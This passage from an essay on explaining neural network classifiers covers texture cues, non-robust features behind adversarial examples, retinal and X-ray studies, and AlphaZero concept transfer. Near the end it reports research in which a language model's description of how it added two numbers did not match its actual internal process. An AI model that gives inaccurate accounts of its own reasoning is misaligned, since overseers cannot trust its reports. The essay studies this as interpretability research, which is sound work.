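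This result is consistent with BagNet's success, even though BagNet's output doesn't depend on where its patches are, because shuffling also destroys patches that lie across a cut. In a 224-pixel image, a 3 × 3 grid leaves about 44% of possible 33-pixel patches intact, while a 6 × 6 grid leaves only about 3%. Both studies are therefore compatible with the idea that a standard ResNet-50 relies on patterns a few dozen pixels across. Newer training methods reduce this reliance. The same network trained with them kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid.

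Researchers still disagree about how to measure and name these cues. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that when convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in only 4% of the mixed images and the texture in 21%. A percentage of "shape answers" therefore leaves out most of the networks' answers. It also doesn't show how well a network can use either cue, because a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images did.

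Kim and her colleagues made cleaner images of shapes and textures, and networks recognised them far more often (46% for shape and 63% for texture). They also think Burgert's method does not fully account for fine texture. So there is good evidence that networks' classifications depend on local patterns that people can see, but "texture" and "local shape" are rough names for these patterns, and someone who knows only the names will often be wrong about which edits would change a classification.

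### Patterns that people cannot see

Some cues may be invisible to people. For most image classifiers, researchers can make a photograph into an "adversarial example" by changing it too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the network misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these changes exploit patterns that really help to predict what a photograph shows, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as glitches.

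They define a feature f as any function that assigns a number to an image x. For two kinds, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree with the label after the most damaging change δ from a set of permitted small changes:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

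An invented example shows how such a feature could be both reliable and invisible. Suppose photographs have 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Each pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than a reference value in photographs of dogs, and 0.01 darker in photographs of wolves. Individual pixels also vary randomly by about 0.2, so nobody could see the difference. But when the differences from the reference value are added up over the whole photograph, the total averages 100 for dogs and −100 for wolves, and varies randomly by only about 20. The total therefore identifies the animal almost every time. Darkening every pixel in a typical dog photograph by 0.02 changes its total from 100 to −100, so the dog is classified as a wolf.

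To test whether real networks use patterns like this, Ilyas and his colleagues changed training images very slightly so that a trained network misclassified them. They then labelled each image with the wrong class the network had given it, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

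| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, each with a new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, with the same new label for every image of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. If every dog in the training images is labelled "cat", someone who learned from what he could see would call every dog in the test a cat and get them all wrong. The new networks in the last row were right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, so they must have learned something else from the images that also holds in ordinary photographs.

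Later work has complicated this explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network. Ilyas and his colleagues had already acknowledged that such bugs exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, since a feature that really described images should also help networks trained without labels. Neither objection refutes the main finding that networks trained with labels can pick up predictive patterns that people don't see.

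Ilyas and his colleagues go too far when they infer that an explanation cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as networks rely on these patterns. A pattern that nobody can see may still be easy to describe. The pattern in the dog and wolf example takes one sentence to state, and anyone with a computer can check for it. Other invisible patterns may have no short description, but we cannot conclude that just from their being invisible.

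*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a slight change to an image could mislead the network by disturbing its response to the nose, and a correct explanation would include "nose".

### Conforming to a rule and knowing it tacitly

These experiments show that a classifier's answers depend on cues. But an explicit account also states a rule, such as "if there are fingers on a greenish background, answer 'tench'", and a network may give the answers the rule requires without working as the rule suggests. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a way to distinguish networks that work as a rule suggests from those that only give the same answers. Budding (2025) applies it to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

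A system has *explicit* knowledge of a rule if the rule is written down inside it and the system looks it up. It merely *conforms* to a rule if its answers match the rule. Budding gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers might fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat, floppy ears mean dog" and "slitted pupils mean cat, round pupils mean dog" equally well. Davies's *tacit* knowledge lies between the two. The rule isn't written anywhere, but it describes a structure that causes the answers.

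Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge:

1. The system's inputs and outputs stand for something, so that we can say which of them belong together.
2. Whenever several inputs and outputs follow the same pattern, a single mechanism inside the system is responsible for all of them.
3. Inputs that belong together share some property that brings this mechanism into play.

The plus-sign networks show the difference the second condition makes. Of the 512 black-and-white images, 64 contain a complete vertical bar. In the bar network, unit V is active for all 64, and forcing it to 0 lowers each image's score by 1. V is therefore a common cause, and the network tacitly knows the rule "a complete vertical bar counts towards a plus sign". A network that memorised the same 64 images with a separate unit for each would have no common cause, because forcing one unit to 0 would change the score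 of only one image. The tally network has no common cause either.

Davies denied that ordinary neural networks could meet his third condition. In these networks, the word "coffee" produces somewhat different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no property that all inputs about coffee share. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity is enough for the same mechanism to process those words.

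Her main evidence comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who found the part of a language model that seemed most responsible for a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location. They then edited that part's weights so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The edit also changed the model's answers to reworded questions, but mostly left unrelated facts alone. We would expect this if one mechanism handled all the questions about the tower's location.

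Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to reworded questions, and others affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that editing other parts of the model could work about as well as editing the part Meng's method picked out, so the method may not reliably find where a fact is stored.

Image classifiers can more easily meet the condition of a common mechanism in some cases. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the image, so a single mechanism probably handles similar curves wherever they appear. This is less clear for kinds such as dogs, because a network might use quite different features for dachshunds and Great Danes.

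A network can have tacit knowledge of a rule, in Davies's sense, even if no one can say what the common mechanism responds to. That includes cases where the mechanism responds to an alien concept. His account therefore explains what it means for verdicts to depend on a rule, but researchers still have to find the rule and put it into words.

### Finding out how networks tell men's eyes from women's

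The best test of whether people can find a network's cues is a task people could not already do, such as telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors had no reason to think this was possible until Poplin and colleagues at Google showed in 2018 that a network could do it with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that the network gives a randomly chosen photograph of a man's eye a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen photograph of a woman's eye 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

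Poplin and his colleagues also highlighted the areas of the photographs that most influenced the network. The optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was highlighted in 78% of the photographs they examined, and the blood vessels in 71%. Doctors could see from this which areas mattered but not which features the network used within them, just as a trainee chick-sexer instructed only to "look at the bead" wouldn't know what to look for there.

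Yamashita and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, compared the sexes on measurements that eye doctors already knew how to make. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), women's retinas were greener and bluer in the photographs, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the centre of vision. A formula that combined several measurements reached 77.9%, which is an accuracy according to the original study's summary but an AUC according to the later article. If it was an AUC, we can compare it with the network's 0.97, and the measurements captured much of the information but far from all of it.

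Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) replied in a letter that nobody had yet replicated Poplin's result. Others soon replicated it. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a network that was trained on 84,743 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93. On 252 photographs from a different clinic, it was right 78.6% of the time. It did much better on healthy eyes (85.4%) than on eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision (69.4%), which suggests that some of its cues are in the fovea.

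Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, criticised the earlier search for measurements because it had tested about 40 of them on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about two of 40 useless measurements to look significant by chance. Doctors had also chosen the measurements themselves, so even if a difference was real, networks might not use it.

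Delavari and her or his colleagues instead let a network suggest what to measure. They trained it on 4,746 photographs and used several methods to visualise what affected its verdicts. From these pictures they drew up 14 precise hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine passed. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five passed again. In men's eyes:

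- the blood vessels were longer in total
- they had more branches
- they had more branching points
- they covered more of the upper outer part of the retina
- the area around the optic disc was darker

These cues are easy to state, but four of them concern the blood vessels and may largely measure the same thing, since a longer network of vessels usually has more branches.

The researchers then taught the differences to 26 eye doctors. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance, and no better than 31 people without medical expertise. After a brief training session, they improved by 2.63 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual conventions of psychology.

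The study by Delavari's team is the closest parallel to the chick-sexing experiment. Biederman and Shiffrar learned the cue from an expert who could tell them where to look and agreed with their sketch. Delavari's team went further because they had only a network to learn from, and they taught doctors to make a distinction that no doctor had known how to make.

But the tests on new photographs compared men's eyes with women's. They did not check how editing a photograph changes the network's classification. The network inspired the hypotheses, and it may rely on some of these differences or on others that correlate with them. A direct test would be to lengthen the vessels in a photograph of a woman's eye and see whether the network then classifies it as male. The study therefore shows that people can use a successful network to discover teachable facts about eyes, but it gives weaker evidence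 that those facts explain the network's classifications.

A BagNet trained on retinal photographs predicted sex about as well as an ordinary network, which adds to the case for local cues. Delavari and colleagues report that most of its evidence for "male" came from the optic disc and most of its evidence for "female" came from the macula, the area around the fovea. The BagNet's designers still could not say which properties of these areas mattered.

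### Recorded race in X-rays

Researchers had less success finding the cues in another medical case. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, although radiologists know of no way to tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

The researchers tested several possible explanations, and none accounted for the result. Body-mass index, for example, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diseases in a patient's record reached 0.61. The researchers also could not trace the cue to one part of the image or one level of detail. The networks still predicted race well from images filtered so heavily that people could no longer make out any anatomy.

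One possible reason for this failure is that the researchers looked mainly at patients' bodies. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, examined how hospitals take and process the images. He found that technical settings influenced the networks' predictions of race, partly because the mix of settings differed between racial groups in the data. A network could then learn to predict race from how a hospital made the image, much as BagNet learned to recognise a fish from the way anglers hold it.

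These settings explain only part of the networks' success, so nobody has a full list of the cues. But Lotter's result shows why a failed search is weak evidence that a cue cannot be stated, since the search may have covered the wrong things. The networks in the retinal studies could also have picked up differences in how the clinics that supplied their training data photograph men and women. The lower accuracy on photographs from another clinic is compatible with this, though different patients and cameras could also explain it.

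### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People may be able to learn a network's cue from examples even when nobody can put it into words. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Like an image classifier, AlphaZero's network evaluates its input, a chess position, without giving reasons.

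The researchers looked for directions in the activity of AlphaZero's network that corresponded to new chess concepts. They kept only concepts that seemed absent from human games and that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by showing it examples. They then gave four grandmasters positions to solve, showed them AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and tested them on new positions. All four did better on the new positions.

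This suggests that people can learn at least some concepts that a network has developed and people have not. It doesn't show that people can learn all such concepts, because the researchers selected those easiest to teach. With only four players, some of the improvement may also have come from practice.

The result also does not amount to an explicit account. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves without being given a definition of the concept, as chick sexers traditionally learn from sorted birds. They may have put some of it into words for themselves, but they could also have gained an ability they could not explain. In that case, the problem of explanation would have moved from the network to people.

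### Whether a classifier can fail to notice a cue

The remaining claim in the unnoticed-cue model is that the recogniser does not notice its cues. For a classifier that only outputs scores, this seems too obvious to need evidence. It can output "tench" but has no way to represent that it relied on fingers, and training on labels does not reward it for developing one.

One view is that calling such cues unnoticed is misleading. A machine that sorts coins by diameter doesn't notice the diameter, but nobody would say it overlooks it. When we say that a person hasn't noticed something, we usually imply that she could have. The woman whose twin nephews pause for different lengths of time can hear the pauses, could have noticed the difference by comparing them, and can listen for it once someone tells her. A plain classifier can't do any of this, so comparing it to her suggests a kind of ignorance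 that only a more capable system could have.

On another view, a classifier notices a cue if it has the information that its verdict depends on that cue, in a form it can use for other purposes. This doesn't require consciousness, and it makes the claim that classifiers recognise by unnoticed cues informative, because some networks could have such information while others lack it. Suppose we add a second output to a classifier and train it to estimate how much the tench score would drop if the fingers in the image were covered. We could then use that output to warn users when the label "tench" depended mainly on a hand, which we couldn't do with the output of a plain classifier of the same accuracy.

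The second view is more useful for comparing systems, but which view is right makes little difference to whether an explicit account exists. A chick sexer who notices the curve of the bead and one who does not may use the same cue, and an outsider can describe it in the same words in both cases.

Noticing is easier to test in models that can answer questions about themselves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. They report that the model used two pathways at once. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

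This resembles the unnoticed-cue model more closely than anything a plain classifier does. The language model's answer depended on a process that outsiders could find and describe, but its own description of that process was wrong. People also sometimes explain their behaviour by giving a reason that would usually be sensible. However, the language model's explanation may not have involved any self-observation. It was trained on many texts in which people explain addition, and the most likely continuation of such a text is the school method. We therefore can't tell from the wrong explanation whether the model had no information about its own process or had some and didn't use it.

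Another experiment suggests that models sometimes do have information about their own activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey found the direction in a model's activity that corresponded to a concept, added it during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an unusual thought. In the most successful condition, the best model detected the change and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is unreliable, and detecting an inserted concept is different from identifying which cue decided a verdict.

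The test proposed for chick sexers would address cues more directly. A researcher could give a model that accepts both images and text a photograph of a tench in an angler's hands, and ask whether it would still answer "tench" if the hands were removed. She could then remove them and compare the model's new answer with its prediction. Correct predictions across many photographs and edits would suggest that the model had noticed its cues.

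She would also need to compare the model's predictions of its own verdicts with another model's predictions of them, because a model could predict its verdicts from general knowledge about fish and photographs. Suppose the first model predicts about 80% of its own verdicts correctly. If a second model with the same general knowledge also predicts about 80% of them correctly, the result gives no evidence that the first model used any information about itself. If the second model predicts only 60% correctly, the first probably has some information about its own cues that the second lacks.
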